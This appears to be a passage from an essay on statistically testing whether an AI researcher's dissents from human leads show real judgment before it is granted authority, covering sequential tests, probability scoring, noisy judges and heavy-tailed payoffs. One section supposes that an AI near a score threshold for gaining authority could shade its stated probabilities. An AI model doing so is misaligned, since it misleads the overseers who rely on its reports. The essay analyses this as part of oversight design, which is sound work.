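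The laboratory credits the AI researcher with judgment if the ratio reaches 16, and stops without doing so if it falls to 0.21. These limits come from the error rates. A researcher with real judgment should reach the upper limit 80% of the time, and one relying on luck only 5% of the time, and 0.80/0.05 is 16. For the lower limit, the rates are 20% and 95%, and 0.20/0.95 is about 0.21. From the start, it takes 16 straight wins to reach the upper limit but only 7 straight losses to reach the lower one.

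The average length of the test follows from the logarithm of the ratio. If the true win rate is 60%, each case raises the logarithm by an average of 0.0201. It ends at 2.77 in 80% of tests and at −1.56 in the other 20%, for an average of 1.91, so the test takes an average of about 1.91/0.0201, or 95, cases. If the true win rate is 50%, the same calculation gives about 66 cases. Both are well below the fixed plan's 153.

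Simulations in the book *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) show a similar saving under stricter error limits. With both error rates at 5%, a fixed-size test of a 60% win rate against 50% needs 280 cases. A cautious version of Wald's test took an average of 139 cases when the true rate was 60% and 138 when it was 50%. It was slowest when the true rate was 55%, midway between the two hypotheses, taking 235 cases on average and favoring 60% about half the time. A laboratory that suspects a small edge may therefore not get a quick answer.

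These are averages, and a single test can run longer than the fixed plan. Early stopping also distorts the observed win rate, because a test that ends in the AI researcher's favour tends to end just after a good run. At the extreme, 16 straight wins would end the test with an observed win rate of 100%. Medical trials that stop early have the same problem. Law, Grayling and Mander (2019), in *Optimal curtailed designs for single arm phase II clinical trials*, designed cancer trials that can stop after any patient, and they discuss corrections for the biased response rates that result. Their designs reduced the expected number of patients by 22% to 55% compared with the most popular design.

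Even a fixed plan can safely end once the remaining cases can't change the result. If passing requires 87 wins out of 153, the AI researcher has failed as soon as it has lost 67.

Running the ordinary test repeatedly and stopping at the first pass raises the risk of a false positive. If a laboratory runs it halfway through the 153 cases and again at the end, each time with a 5% false-positive rate, an AI researcher with no edge passes at least once about 8% of the time, and more tests raise that figure further. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* explains that someone who keeps collecting data and checking will typically get a pass eventually, even when there is nothing to find. A laboratory that receives new verdicts every month will be tempted to do this, perhaps without thinking of it as a series of tests.

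The running ratio avoids this problem. When the true win rate is 50%, a win and a loss are equally likely, so the ratio is multiplied on average by (1.2 + 0.8)/2 = 1. It behaves like a gambler's money in fair games, where the chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most 1 in 20. The laboratory can therefore check the ratio whenever it likes and credit the AI researcher if it ever reaches 20, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. This guarantee holds only if every verdict goes into the ratio, including embarrassing ones. However, an AI researcher with a 60% win rate would need about 149 cases on average to reach 20.

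### Starting from a sceptical view

A lead facing a new dissent may want to know how likely the AI researcher is to be right this time, which a pass-or-fail test doesn't show. The lead can estimate this with Bayesian updating, starting from a stated belief about the win rate and revising it after each verdict.

A Beta distribution is a convenient starting belief about a researcher's win rate. Its two parameters act like counts of earlier wins and losses, and each new win or loss adds one to the matching count. A sceptical laboratory might choose Beta(20,20), as if it had already seen 20 wins and 20 losses. This centres the belief on 50% and leaves only about a 10% chance that the win rate is above 60%.

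Suppose the AI researcher wins 12 of its first 18 settled dissents. The belief becomes Beta(32,26), with a mean of 32/58, so the laboratory should give the AI researcher a 55% chance of winning the next dispute, even though its raw win rate is 67%. There is about a 79% chance that the true win rate is above one half and about a 23% chance that it is above 60%. This record would not pass an ordinary significance test, since luck produces at least 12 wins in 18 about 12% of the time.

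The estimate here depends heavily on the starting belief. A laboratory that began with the much less sceptical Beta(2,2) would now put the probability of a win at 64%. The difference shrinks as verdicts accumulate. After 120 wins in 180 verdicts, the more sceptical laboratory would put it at 64% and the other at 66%.

A sceptical starting belief is easy to defend here, because even an AI researcher five points more accurate than the lead wins only 57% of disputes when their errors are independent. A starting belief centred near one half therefore doesn't assume that the AI researcher is bad at research. But someone who disliked deferring to AI systems could choose a belief so sceptical that no realistic record would overcome it. Writing down the starting belief before any verdicts arrive, and also showing the result for a less sceptical one, makes such a choice easy to spot.

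For a low-stakes decision, such as granting a small computing budget, a 55% chance of being right may be enough. For a grant of authority that would be hard to withdraw, a laboratory will also care how often its rule would promote an AI researcher with no edge. Bayesian updating does not automatically control that rate, because a rule that promotes the AI researcher as soon as the chance of a real edge exceeds 95% still involves repeated looks at the record.

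### What 129 moments at Anthropic can support

Anthropic's comparison of next steps is the closest published thing to a record of this kind. It drew on Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which Anthropic researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. Various Claude models, given only the work up to that point, proposed a next step. A separate Claude, given the session's outcome, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

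Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice in 51% of the 129 moments. Mythos Preview did so in 64% of them in April 2026. If the moments were independent, the 95% interval would be about 42% to 60% for Opus 4.5 and about 56% to 72% for Mythos Preview. Luck is a poor explanation for Mythos Preview's result, since 129 flips of a fair coin would do as well less than once in a thousand tries.

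The improvement from one model to the next is less certain. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a gain of 13 points, plus or minus about 12. Both models faced the same moments, so McNemar's test would be better suited and would probably give a narrower margin. But it requires the number of moments at which only one of the two models beat the researcher, and Anthropic gives only the totals.

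Statistical uncertainty is a smaller problem than the choice of moments. They were all detours, so Anthropic says the study is not a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgment. When Anthropic ran the test on 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step had already been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

The two figures show how much the result depends on the choice of cases. A model that wins 64% of the time at detours and 20% of the time elsewhere would win 42% of the time on an even mixture of the two. It would win half the time only if detours made up more than two-thirds of all moments, and nobody has published the real proportion.

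Anthropic ran the second set to check whether the judge was biased. The result rules out a judge that always favours Claude, but not one that relies on hindsight. A judge that simply marked researchers down when their sessions went wrong and up when they went right would also produce a high figure for the first set and a low one for the second. The comparison was also uneven, because the outcome of the researcher's step was available to the judge, while nobody had tried the model's step.

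The models also had to propose a step at every moment, whether or not they would have objected to the researcher's plan unprompted, so the figures don't establish a 64% win rate for dissents. Anthropic presents the figures mainly as a way to compare models over time, and they are more convincing for that purpose because every model faced the same selection and was judged by the same method.

### Scoring probabilities instead of counting wins

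Counting wins gives a dispute between estimates of 51% and 49% the same weight as one between 90% and 10%. If both sides record probabilities, as in the filtering entry, the laboratory can score those instead. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) explains the two most common scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

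In the filtering case, the AI researcher put the chance of a reduction of at least 3 points at 30%, and the lead put it at 5%. Lower Brier scores are better in this table.

| Result | AI researcher's Brier score | Lead's Brier score | Whose forecast fitted better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction of at least 3 points | 0.49 | 0.90 | AI researcher's, by a factor of 6 |
| Smaller reduction or none | 0.09 | 0.0025 | Lead's, by a factor of about 1.4 |

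Each factor in the last column is the ratio of the probabilities that the two sides gave to the result, and its logarithm is the difference between their log scores. Adding these differences over many disputes is therefore equivalent to multiplying the factors, which gives the running ratio from Wald's test with the two sides' own probabilities in place of 60% and 50%.

This can take far fewer cases than counting. If the AI researcher's 30% were exactly right in a series of similar disputes, the ratio would reach 20 after roughly a dozen cases on average, even though the AI researcher would lose most of them. But if the true chance were about 15%, the two sides would be about equally wrong, and their scores might not differ clearly for a very long time.

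Both scores are "proper", which means forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probabilities they actually believe. If the AI researcher believes the probability is 30% and says so, its expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If it exaggerates and says 50%, its score is 0.25 whatever happens.

That protection disappears if the reward depends on crossing a threshold. MacKay saw this in the football prediction tournaments his mathematics department ran at the University of York. He was leading the first one with a few matches to go, so he switched to more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, to make sure he could not lose. A competitor just behind the leader has the opposite incentive, to exaggerate and hope for luck. An AI researcher that would gain authority at a certain score could face the same incentives as it neared that score. Recording the probabilities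 for a batch of dissents before any is settled would weaken those incentives, because nobody would yet know who was ahead.

Scores are also noisy when the forecasters are similarly accurate. MacKay compares a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, all near 50%, with one who is always 10 points off. The error worsens the second forecaster's Brier score by an average of 0.01 per question, while luck moves the gap between the two scores by about 0.10 on a single question. Over 100 questions, luck moves the average gap by about 0.01, which equals the effect of the error, so the worse forecaster still scores better 16% of the time. Over 400 questions, this falls to 2%.

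*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, from the journal of the forecasting platform Metaculus, used a simulation to test how often the better forecaster wins. It drew 1,000 true probabilities at random, generated an outcome for each, and compared a perfect forecaster with others whose forecasts contained varying amounts of random error. It repeated this 1,000 times. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard paired test at the 5% level detected the difference less than half the time. With 50 questions, the worst forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and a forecaster with half as much error as the worst did so about 24% of the time.

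One reader of the simulation asked whether a difference that 100 questions can't reveal matters. The author replied that being consistently off by 10 percentage points does matter. That seems right for a laboratory, because small errors in judgment add up over hundreds of decisions a year. Dissents should be more informative than typical forecasting questions because the two sides disagree. How much more informative depends on how far apart their probabilities are, which is another reason to record those probabilities.

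## Allowing for wrong verdicts, related disagreements and the best of many

Detecting a 60% win rate takes 153 settled dissents if every verdict is correct and every dissent is independent. But judges sometimes name the wrong side, and one mistaken belief can lead an AI researcher to raise ten dissents. Allowing for these two problems alone can raise the number to about 1,200. A laboratory also has to deal with cases that never get a verdict and with the temptation to pick the best record among many.

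### What wrong verdicts cost

Suppose a verdict names the right side with probability r, whichever side that is. An AI researcher with a true win rate of p can get a recorded win in two ways. It may be right and get a correct verdict, which has probability pr, or it may be wrong and get a mistaken one, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − r). Adding these gives

observed win rate = 0.5 + (2r − 1)(p − 0.5)

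With a verdict accuracy r of 80%, a true win rate of 60% shows up as 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 56%, so the edge over chance shrinks from ten points to six. The number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of the edge, so the laboratory needs about 1/(2r − 1)² times as many. Here that is 1/0.36, or about 2.8, which raises the number from 153 to 425.

A laboratory that still used 153 cases would keep a false-positive rate of 5%, because random mistakes leave a 50% win rate at 50%. Its power would fall from 80% to about 44%, so it would miss an AI researcher with a real edge more than half the time.

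Medical researchers face a milder version of this problem. *Stroke aetiological classification reliability and effect on trial sample size* estimates that a trial needing 392 patients would need 444 if doctors misclassified 5% of the strokes, and 663 if they misclassified 20%. A 20% error rate therefore increases the sample needed by 69%, compared with 178% for dissents, probably because a misclassified patient only dilutes the effect, while a wrong verdict takes a win from one side and gives it to the other.

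### From agreement to accuracy

A laboratory rarely knows how accurate its verdicts are, but it can have two judges assess the same disputes and count how often they agree. If both judges have accuracy r and make mistakes independently, they agree with probability a = r² + (1 − r)². This rearranges to (2r − 1)² = 2a − 1, so the number of cases needed grows by a factor of 1/(2a − 1).

| Agreement between two judges | Implied verdict accuracy | Factor | Settled dissents needed for a 60% win rate |
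|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 1.25 | about 191 |
| 68% | 80% | 2.8 | 425 |
| 60% | 72% | 5 | 765 |
| 53% | 62% | 17 | about 2,550 |

The rows for 68% and 53% use the agreement figures from Baig and colleagues. Varying the 68% within its margin of error of 11 points gives a range of about 260 to 1,090 settled dissents. The 68% was also the highest of eight figures for different combinations of discussion and confidence, so it is more likely to be too high by chance. Some of the other figures were below 50%, where the formula has no solution.

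### Judges who make the same mistakes

Two judges who learned the same wrong lesson will agree without being right. If their errors have a correlation of c, the formula becomes

(2r − 1)² = 1 − 2(1 − a)/(1 − c)

If two judges agree in 68% of disputes, a correlation of 0.2 between them lowers their implied accuracy from 80% to 72% and raises the number of cases needed from 425 to 765. At a correlation of 0.36, the judges could be right only half the time and still agree that often, in which case no number of their verdicts would be enough. Agreement alone can't rule this out because, as *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) points out, the correlation between two judges is separate from their error rates.

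AI judges often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven developers answer 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time.

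Mixing developers hardly helped, since the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step strengthened the correlation. Comparable panels of people were equivalent to roughly four to six independent judges, although that estimate treats the people as interchangeable. Kohli tested classification and simple preference questions, so the exact figures may not apply to research disputes. Still, a laboratory should be wary of treating an AI panel's unanimous verdict as close to certain.

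A judge's bias towards one side distorts the observed win rate differently. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of the cases where the AI researcher was right but only 70% of those where the lead was right. The average accuracy is still 80%, but an AI researcher that is right in half its disputes will appear to win 60% of them (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3). Collecting more verdicts would only make the laboratory more confident in the wrong figure. With the opposite bias, an AI researcher with a true win rate of 60% would appear to win 46%.

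*A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* describes a similar choice of judge in medicine. A doctor at the trial site knows the patient's history and may be influenced by it, while a central assessor sees only the recording of the examination. For dissents, the lead is like the site doctor and an outside judge is like the central assessor. The paper notes that there is little evidence on which approach is better in which setting.

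If the laboratory knows how the judge errs, it can correct the observed rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, review a standard correction that works backwards from the judge's error rates:

true win rate = (observed win rate + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the judge's accuracy when the AI researcher was right, and q₀ is its accuracy when the lead was right. For the judge with the 90% and 70% rates, an observed 60% becomes (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6, or 50%. The laboratory would estimate both rates from a calibration set, a smaller group of disputes with known answers that the judge has also assessed. Chen and colleagues show that estimating the judge's average error on that set and subtracting it gives more precise results than this correction in large samples.

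These corrections remove the bias but can't recover the information lost to wrong verdicts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the standard correction becomes unstable when q₀ + q₁ − 1 is small. With a judge who is right 62% of the time, the correction multiplies sampling error by about four. Chen and colleagues also assume that the calibration cases are a random sample. Disputes that an experiment can settle are probably easier to judge than the rest, so a laboratory that calibrates on them would tend to overrate its judges.

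### Ten dissents from one belief

Suppose the AI researcher in the filtering case believes that small models are generally too weak to show whether a training method works. In one month it might object for that reason to ten decisions, including stopping the filtering work and running a small-model test of a new optimiser. If the belief is right, the researcher will probably win most of the ten disputes. Those wins would be strong evidence about that one belief but much weaker evidence about the researcher's judgment in general.

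Statisticians allow for this with the design effect. If dissents come in groups of m and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the observed win rate is larger than for independent dissents by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The number of cases needed grows by the same factor. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, it is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8. A correlation of 0.2 means that when an AI researcher wins one dispute in a group, the chance of winning any other in that group rises from, say, 50% to 60%.

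By coincidence, this factor is almost the same as the one for a verdict accuracy of 80%. Applying both gives 153 × 2.8 × 2.8, or about 1,200 settled dissents. For a 70% win rate, the same corrections raise the number from 37 to about 290.

Unlike ignoring wrong verdicts, treating related dissents as independent lets more lucky researchers pass. With these groups, an AI researcher with no edge would pass the ordinary test on 153 cases about 16% of the time instead of 5%. The running ratio from Wald's test has the same weakness. Ten straight wins multiply it by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, even if they all came from one belief.

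Extra dissents from the same belief soon add little information. With a correlation of 0.2, ten dissents count as 10/2.8, or about 3.6 independent ones, and even a thousand would count as fewer than five. Kohli used the same formula to work out how many independent judges the nine judges were equivalent to. A laboratory therefore learns more from dissents on new topics than from further disputes over the same one.

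Running many copies of one model creates larger groups of related dissents. Ten copies that each raise 20 dissents a month produce 200, but the copies share their training and probably many of their beliefs. A laboratory that counted all 200 as independent would greatly overstate how much it had learned about the model.

Nobody has published a correlation for dissents, but there are comparable figures for AI evaluations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* compares standard errors that allow for groups of related questions with naive ones that don't. On a test that asks the same 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, the standard error that allowed for grouping was 1.88 times the naive one. Squaring this gives a design effect of 3.5, which for groups of ten means a correlation of about 0.28. Two reading tests with several questions on each passage had design effects of about 1.2 and 9.3. An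 assumed design effect of 2.8 is well within this range, but the range is wide enough that a laboratory should estimate its own.

To do so, it has to label each dissent with its topic and main reason when the AI researcher raises it. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, then handles related cases by repeatedly drawing whole groups at random from the data and measuring how much the result varies. This works poorly with only a few groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the usual normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points and tests a Bayesian alternative that gives each group its own success rate.

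Disagreements may also be related even when their topics differ. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of events that all have the same hidden probability, either 1/4 or 3/4 with equal chances. A forecaster who correctly puts each event at 1/2 beforehand will do worse than whichever rival happened to guess the hidden value. Much of an AI researcher's record for a year could similarly depend on one fact, such as whether results from small models carry over to large ones. A researcher that guessed right would look excellent across many apparently separate topics.

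### Cases that stay undecided

A win rate covers only settled dissents, which may differ from the undecided ones. Suppose the AI researcher raises 240 dissents in a year. It wins 90 and loses 60, and the other 90 remain undecided, so its win rate is 90/150, or 60%.

| What would have happened in the 90 undecided cases | Win rate over all 240 |
|---|---|
| The lead was right in all of them | 90/240 = 37.5% |
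| The AI researcher was right in a third of them | 120/240 = 50% |
| The AI researcher was right in 60% of them | 144/240 = 60% |
| The AI researcher was right in all of them | 180/240 = 75% |

The gap between the extremes always equals the undecided share, here 37.5 percentage points, and collecting more dissents of the same kind doesn't narrow it. If the win rate among settled dissents is 60%, the overall win rate stays above one half in the worst case only if fewer than a sixth of all dissents are undecided.

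The extremes are unlikely, so the second row is more useful. The AI researcher's edge disappears if it would have won only a third of the undecided cases, and the laboratory may well find that plausible. The filtering dissent got its verdict because another team happened to train the larger model and saw an effect. People are more likely to notice and report an effect than its absence, so such accidental tests may settle more of the AI researcher's wins than its losses.

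### The best of 20 researchers

A laboratory with 20 AI researchers will naturally look first at the one with the best record. An AI researcher that only guesses has about a 4.9% chance of winning at least 20 of 30 disputes. If all 20 only guess, independently, the chance that at least one of them wins 20 or more is 1 − 0.951²⁰, or about 64%. The best of them wins about 20 disputes on average, but its expected number of wins in the next 30 is only 15.

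The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% false-positive rate by the number of researchers. Each researcher's chance of passing by luck can then be at most 0.25%, which requires 24 wins out of 30. The stricter rule also misses more good researchers. One with a true win rate of 70% reaches the uncorrected threshold of 20 wins 73% of the time, but reaches 24 wins only 16% of the time. Restoring 80% power for a 60% win rate raises the required sample size from 153 to about 330 for each researcher.

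*evalci* offers two less strict methods. Both rank researchers from smallest to largest p-value, the probability that luck alone would produce a record at least as good as theirs. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, and credits researchers until one misses the limit. This keeps the chance of crediting even one lucky researcher at or below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of lucky researchers among those credited. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with twice that, the third with three times that and so on, and credits every researcher up to the last one whose p-value meets its limit.

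Suppose the three best p-values are 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.7%, and the other 17 are far larger. Only the best researcher passes under Holm's method, because 0.4% is above 5%/19, while all three pass under the looser Benjamini-Hochberg method. Benjamini-Hochberg would be reasonable for choosing whose objections to read more carefully, but Holm's method should be used for granting authority, since even one researcher who passed by luck could do lasting harm.

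The correction has to count every comparison the laboratory made, including those it never reported. Searching one AI researcher's record for its best topic among 20 counts as 20 comparisons. A laboratory can avoid the correction by using the old record to pick the best researcher, then testing that researcher only on new dissents. If the 20 researchers are copies of one model with the same instructions, they should all be about equally skilled, so pooling their records makes more sense than looking for the best one.

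Scoring probabilities instead of counting wins doesn't remove the problem. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) simulated a tournament with 300 forecasters and 100 questions. The forecasters' typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points, and each forecast was too high or too low at random. A forecaster whose typical error was five points smaller than another's scored better about 75% of the time. But the tournament winner was most often around the 100th most accurate forecaster, and the best forecasters never won.

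This happens because the best forecasters give nearly the same probabilities and so get nearly the same score. Less accurate forecasters score worse on average, but their scores vary more, and in a large field some of them, by luck, err toward the actual outcome on most questions.

The result depends on some forecasters being almost perfect. When Aldous raised everyone's errors by 5 to 15 points, better forecasters again became more likely to win, though less reliably than one might expect. The simulated errors were independent, but Aldous acknowledges that real forecasters see the same evidence and tend to err in the same direction. AI researchers are unlikely to be nearly perfect about open research questions, so the extreme result probably doesn't apply to them. The milder result still makes a top score weak evidence that the forecaster who earned it is the best.

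Competition can make this worse, because forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate when only the top scorer wins a prize (Witkowski 2021, *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*).

Past results become informative with enough cases. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) studied two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Early on, measures such as intelligence tests helped to predict who would do well, but past accuracy became the better predictor as results accumulated. The number of cases needed to pick out a good forecaster also grows slowly with the number of candidates. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo et al., 2021) proves that the number of events needed to find a nearly best forecaster grows at least with the logarithm of the number of forecasters. It also describes a method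 that achieves this rate for independent events. At that rate, going from 20 candidates to 400 only doubles the number of events needed.

### A worksheet for the four corrections

The laboratory should fill in the worksheet before it looks at any win rates, because someone who already knows the result can easily find a correlation or accuracy that suits that result. The example uses a 60% win rate, a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power.

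| Step | What to enter | Calculation in the example | Settled dissents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The win rate worth detecting | 60% against 50% | 153 |
| 1. Wrong verdicts | Agreement between two judges, a, lowered if they probably share mistakes | a = 68%, so multiply by 1/(2 × 0.68 − 1) = 2.8 | 425 |
| 2. Related disagreements | Dissents per group, m, and their correlation, ρ | m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, so multiply by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 | about 1,200 |
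| 3. Undecided cases | Wins, losses and undecided cases | 90, 60 and 90, so the win rate over all cases is between 37.5% and 75% | still about 1,200, with the range reported beside the win rate |
| 4. Best of many | The number of researchers or topics compared | 20, so test at 0.25% instead of 5%, which multiplies the number by about 2.2 | about 2,600 for each researcher |

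## When a few dissents carry most of the value

The calculations so far count every win equally. But winning a dispute over whether to rerun a noisy evaluation might save 300 hours of computing, while the filtering dissent could have saved 10,000. A win rate doesn't reflect such differences, which can be seen by comparing two invented AI researchers with ten settled dissents each. The payoff of a dissent is the computing time the laboratory would have saved by following it, or wasted if the dissent was wrong.

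| | Researcher A | Researcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Small wins (300 hours saved) | 2 | 8 |
| Large wins (10,000 hours saved) | 1 | 0 |
| Small losses (300 hours wasted) | 7 | 1 |
| Large losses (10,000 hours wasted) | 0 | 1 |
| Win rate | 30% | 80% |
| Total from always following it | +8,500 hours | −7,900 hours |

Researcher A loses seven disputes out of ten but is still the better guide, because its one large win outweighs all its losses. Researcher B wins eight out of ten, but one of its losses is an objection to a line of work that turns out to be very valuable. Following that objection would lose far more value than the eight wins add.

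If the largest case on each side is left out, though, following A would have wasted 1,500 hours and following B would have saved 2,100. The comparison depends on one dissent from each, and either result could have been luck.

### How uneven research payoffs are

Nobody has published the payoffs of a set of dissents, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of research result, of which citations are the most studied. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, counted the citations that papers by 1.2 million scientists received in their first ten years. Within each field the counts roughly followed a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve and a few papers receive many times the typical number of citations.

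To separate luck from the scientist, they used the Q-model, which treats the impact of a paper as a product:

impact = Q × p

In the model Sinatra and colleagues introduced in 2016, Q is fixed for each scientist, and p is luck, drawn afresh for each paper. According to *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026), the model reproduces the spread of impact across about 2,900 physics careers. A scientist's biggest hit is equally likely to be any of their papers, so its timing is random even though its size partly depends on Q.

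Luck accounted for between 52% (theoretical computer science) and 56% (astronomy) of the variation in the logarithm of citations. The rest came from differences between scientists that persisted from paper to paper. Janosov and colleagues note that luck's share rises when the people compared have similar ability. AI researchers built on the same model are probably more alike than scientists are, so luck would explain more of the difference between them.

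It is doubtful that Q measures ability. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that scientists could produce the same pattern by copying references at random from other papers. It cites studies of repeated misprints suggesting that about 80% of citations are copies. *Chance, Persistent Advantage* also warns against reading Q as ability. It describes how applicants who narrowly won a grant later collected more than twice as much funding as those who narrowly missed. An AI researcher that received a larger budget after one lucky win could build up a similar advantage.

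Citations measure attention, whereas the computing a new method saves in reaching the same performance is closer to what a laboratory wants. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that improvements between 2012 and 2023 made training language models about 3,360 times more efficient by this measure. Replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, the basis of current language models, contributed a factor of 352, and a better way of dividing computing between model size and training data contributed another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gain and the two changes together for 88%. Most of the changes that help equally at every scale improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5.

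Those figures depend on extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, and the list of innovations is incomplete and includes only ideas that the field adopted. Adding the ideas that failed would make the payoffs look even more uneven.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, from about 8 times at one level of performance to 29 times at a more demanding one. A laboratory that tested such an idea on small models would find a modest gain, which is close to the AI researcher's complaint in the filtering case.

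In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had an AI agent work by itself for about ten weeks to improve an image-recognition model. The agent tested roughly 100 hypotheses, one at a time. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, rose by 26.9 percentage points, and the first hypothesis that worked accounted for 21.4 of them, or 79.5%.

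This exaggerates the value of the idea, because the agent started from a weak model and the winning change added a standard component that the model lacked. It is also a single run. In the last phase, on a harder dataset, 18 hypotheses produced two improvements worth 0.26 points in total, so the starting point may affect a lot how uneven a record looks.

Technology companies have better data on what ideas are worth, because they test thousands of them in the same way. In an A/B test, some users of a product see a change and others don't. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) analysed such tests at Microsoft's search engine Bing. The best 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the historical gains, as quoted in the newsletter post *The inequality of A/B testing*. These data include the ideas that failed, though they cover changes to a search engine rather than research directions.

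### Counting rare successes

Suppose a very large payoff follows 2% of an ordinary AI researcher's dissents and 4% of a better one's. At 240 dissents a year, the better one would produce about ten large payoffs a year instead of five, which could easily matter more than anything else in its record. The formula for win rates also shows how many cases it takes to detect the difference:

√n = (1.645 × 0.140 + 0.842 × 0.196) / 0.02 = 19.8

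This gives about 390 settled dissents. The approximation slightly underestimates the number when events are this rare. The exact number is 424, of which at least 14 must have a large payoff.

A shorter record can easily mislead. With 50 settled dissents, the better researcher has no large payoffs 13% of the time. If both researchers have 50, the better one has more large payoffs 61% of the time, they tie 21% of the time, and the ordinary one has more 18% of the time.

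One striking success in 50 cases is slight evidence against the AI researcher. An ordinary researcher would get exactly one 37% of the time, and a better researcher only 27% of the time, because the better one would average about two. People who remember the success will probably draw the opposite conclusion.

Mistaken verdicts matter more here than in a count of ordinary wins. If judges wrongly credit 2% of the dissents without a large payoff with having one, the ordinary researcher appears to succeed about 4% of the time and the better one about 6%. The number of cases needed to tell them apart then rises from 390 to about 700. The laboratory should check every claimed large payoff carefully, which is practical because there are few of them.

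Even so, counting large payoffs is far quicker than waiting for their effect to be detectable in the overall win rate. If the two researchers are otherwise alike, their win rates differ by only two percentage points, and telling 52% from 50% takes about 3,860 settled dissents.

### Why averages settle slowly

Averaging the value of the dissents, instead of counting them, estimates what the laboratory would gain per dissent by following the AI researcher, but the average of a short record can be almost meaningless. Suppose one dissent in 500 saves 100,000 hours and the others save nothing, so the true average is 200 hours. A record of 100 dissents has an 82% chance of containing no such case. Its average is then zero, and if it contains even one, the average is at least 1,000 hours, so no record of that length can give an average close to 200.

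Real payoffs come in many sizes, and a power law is a common way to describe them. The chance of a payoff larger than x is roughly proportional to x^(−α), where α is the tail exponent. With α = 1.5, payoffs above 10,000 hours are about 32 times rarer than payoffs above 1,000 hours. With α = 1.2, they are about 16 times rarer, so very large payoffs make up more of the total.

When α is between 1 and 2, the payoffs have a true average but an infinite variance, so the formulas used so far for sample size no longer work. For ordinary, thin-tailed payoffs, the typical error of an average of n cases shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2). For a power law in this range it shrinks in proportion to n^(−(1 − 1/α)), which is slower. The number of cases m that gives the same stability as n thin-tailed cases follows from setting the two equal:

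m^(1 − 1/α) = n^(1/2), so m = n^(α/(2(α − 1)))

| Tail exponent α | Increase in cases needed to halve the error | Cases that match 30 thin-tailed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | 4 times | 30 |
| 1.8 | 4.8 times | 46 |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 164 |
| 1.3 | 20 times | about 1,590 |
| 1.2 | 64 times | 27,000 |

Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, use a tail exponent of 1.309, close to their estimate from the Bing data. If the value of dissents had a similar tail, a laboratory would need to measure more than a thousand dissents to get an average as stable as one from 30 ordinary measurements. A small error in the exponent would change that number greatly, and the exponent is hard to estimate from a few large values.

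The formula is exact only for stable distributions, whose sums keep the same shape as the individual cases. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, gives a more general measure called κ (kappa). It describes how fast the typical deviation of a sum grows as cases are added. If M(n) is the average distance between the sum of n cases and its expected value, κ satisfies

M(n)/M(1) = n^(1/(2 − κ))

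For a normal distribution, κ is 0 and M(n) grows with the square root of n. The closer κ is to 1, the less an extra case steadies the average. For a stable distribution, κ equals 2 − α, which gives the formula for m again.

Some of Taleb's worked figures are too high by his own definition. He says that matching 30 normal cases takes 120 cases from a Student t distribution and 543 from a Pareto distribution, both with a tail exponent of 3 and therefore finite variance. These numbers come from a shortcut, n^(1/(1 − κ)), but the definition gives an exponent of (2 − κ)/(2(1 − κ)). With the κ values he lists for 30 cases, 0.191 and 0.325, that exponent gives about 45 and 68 cases.

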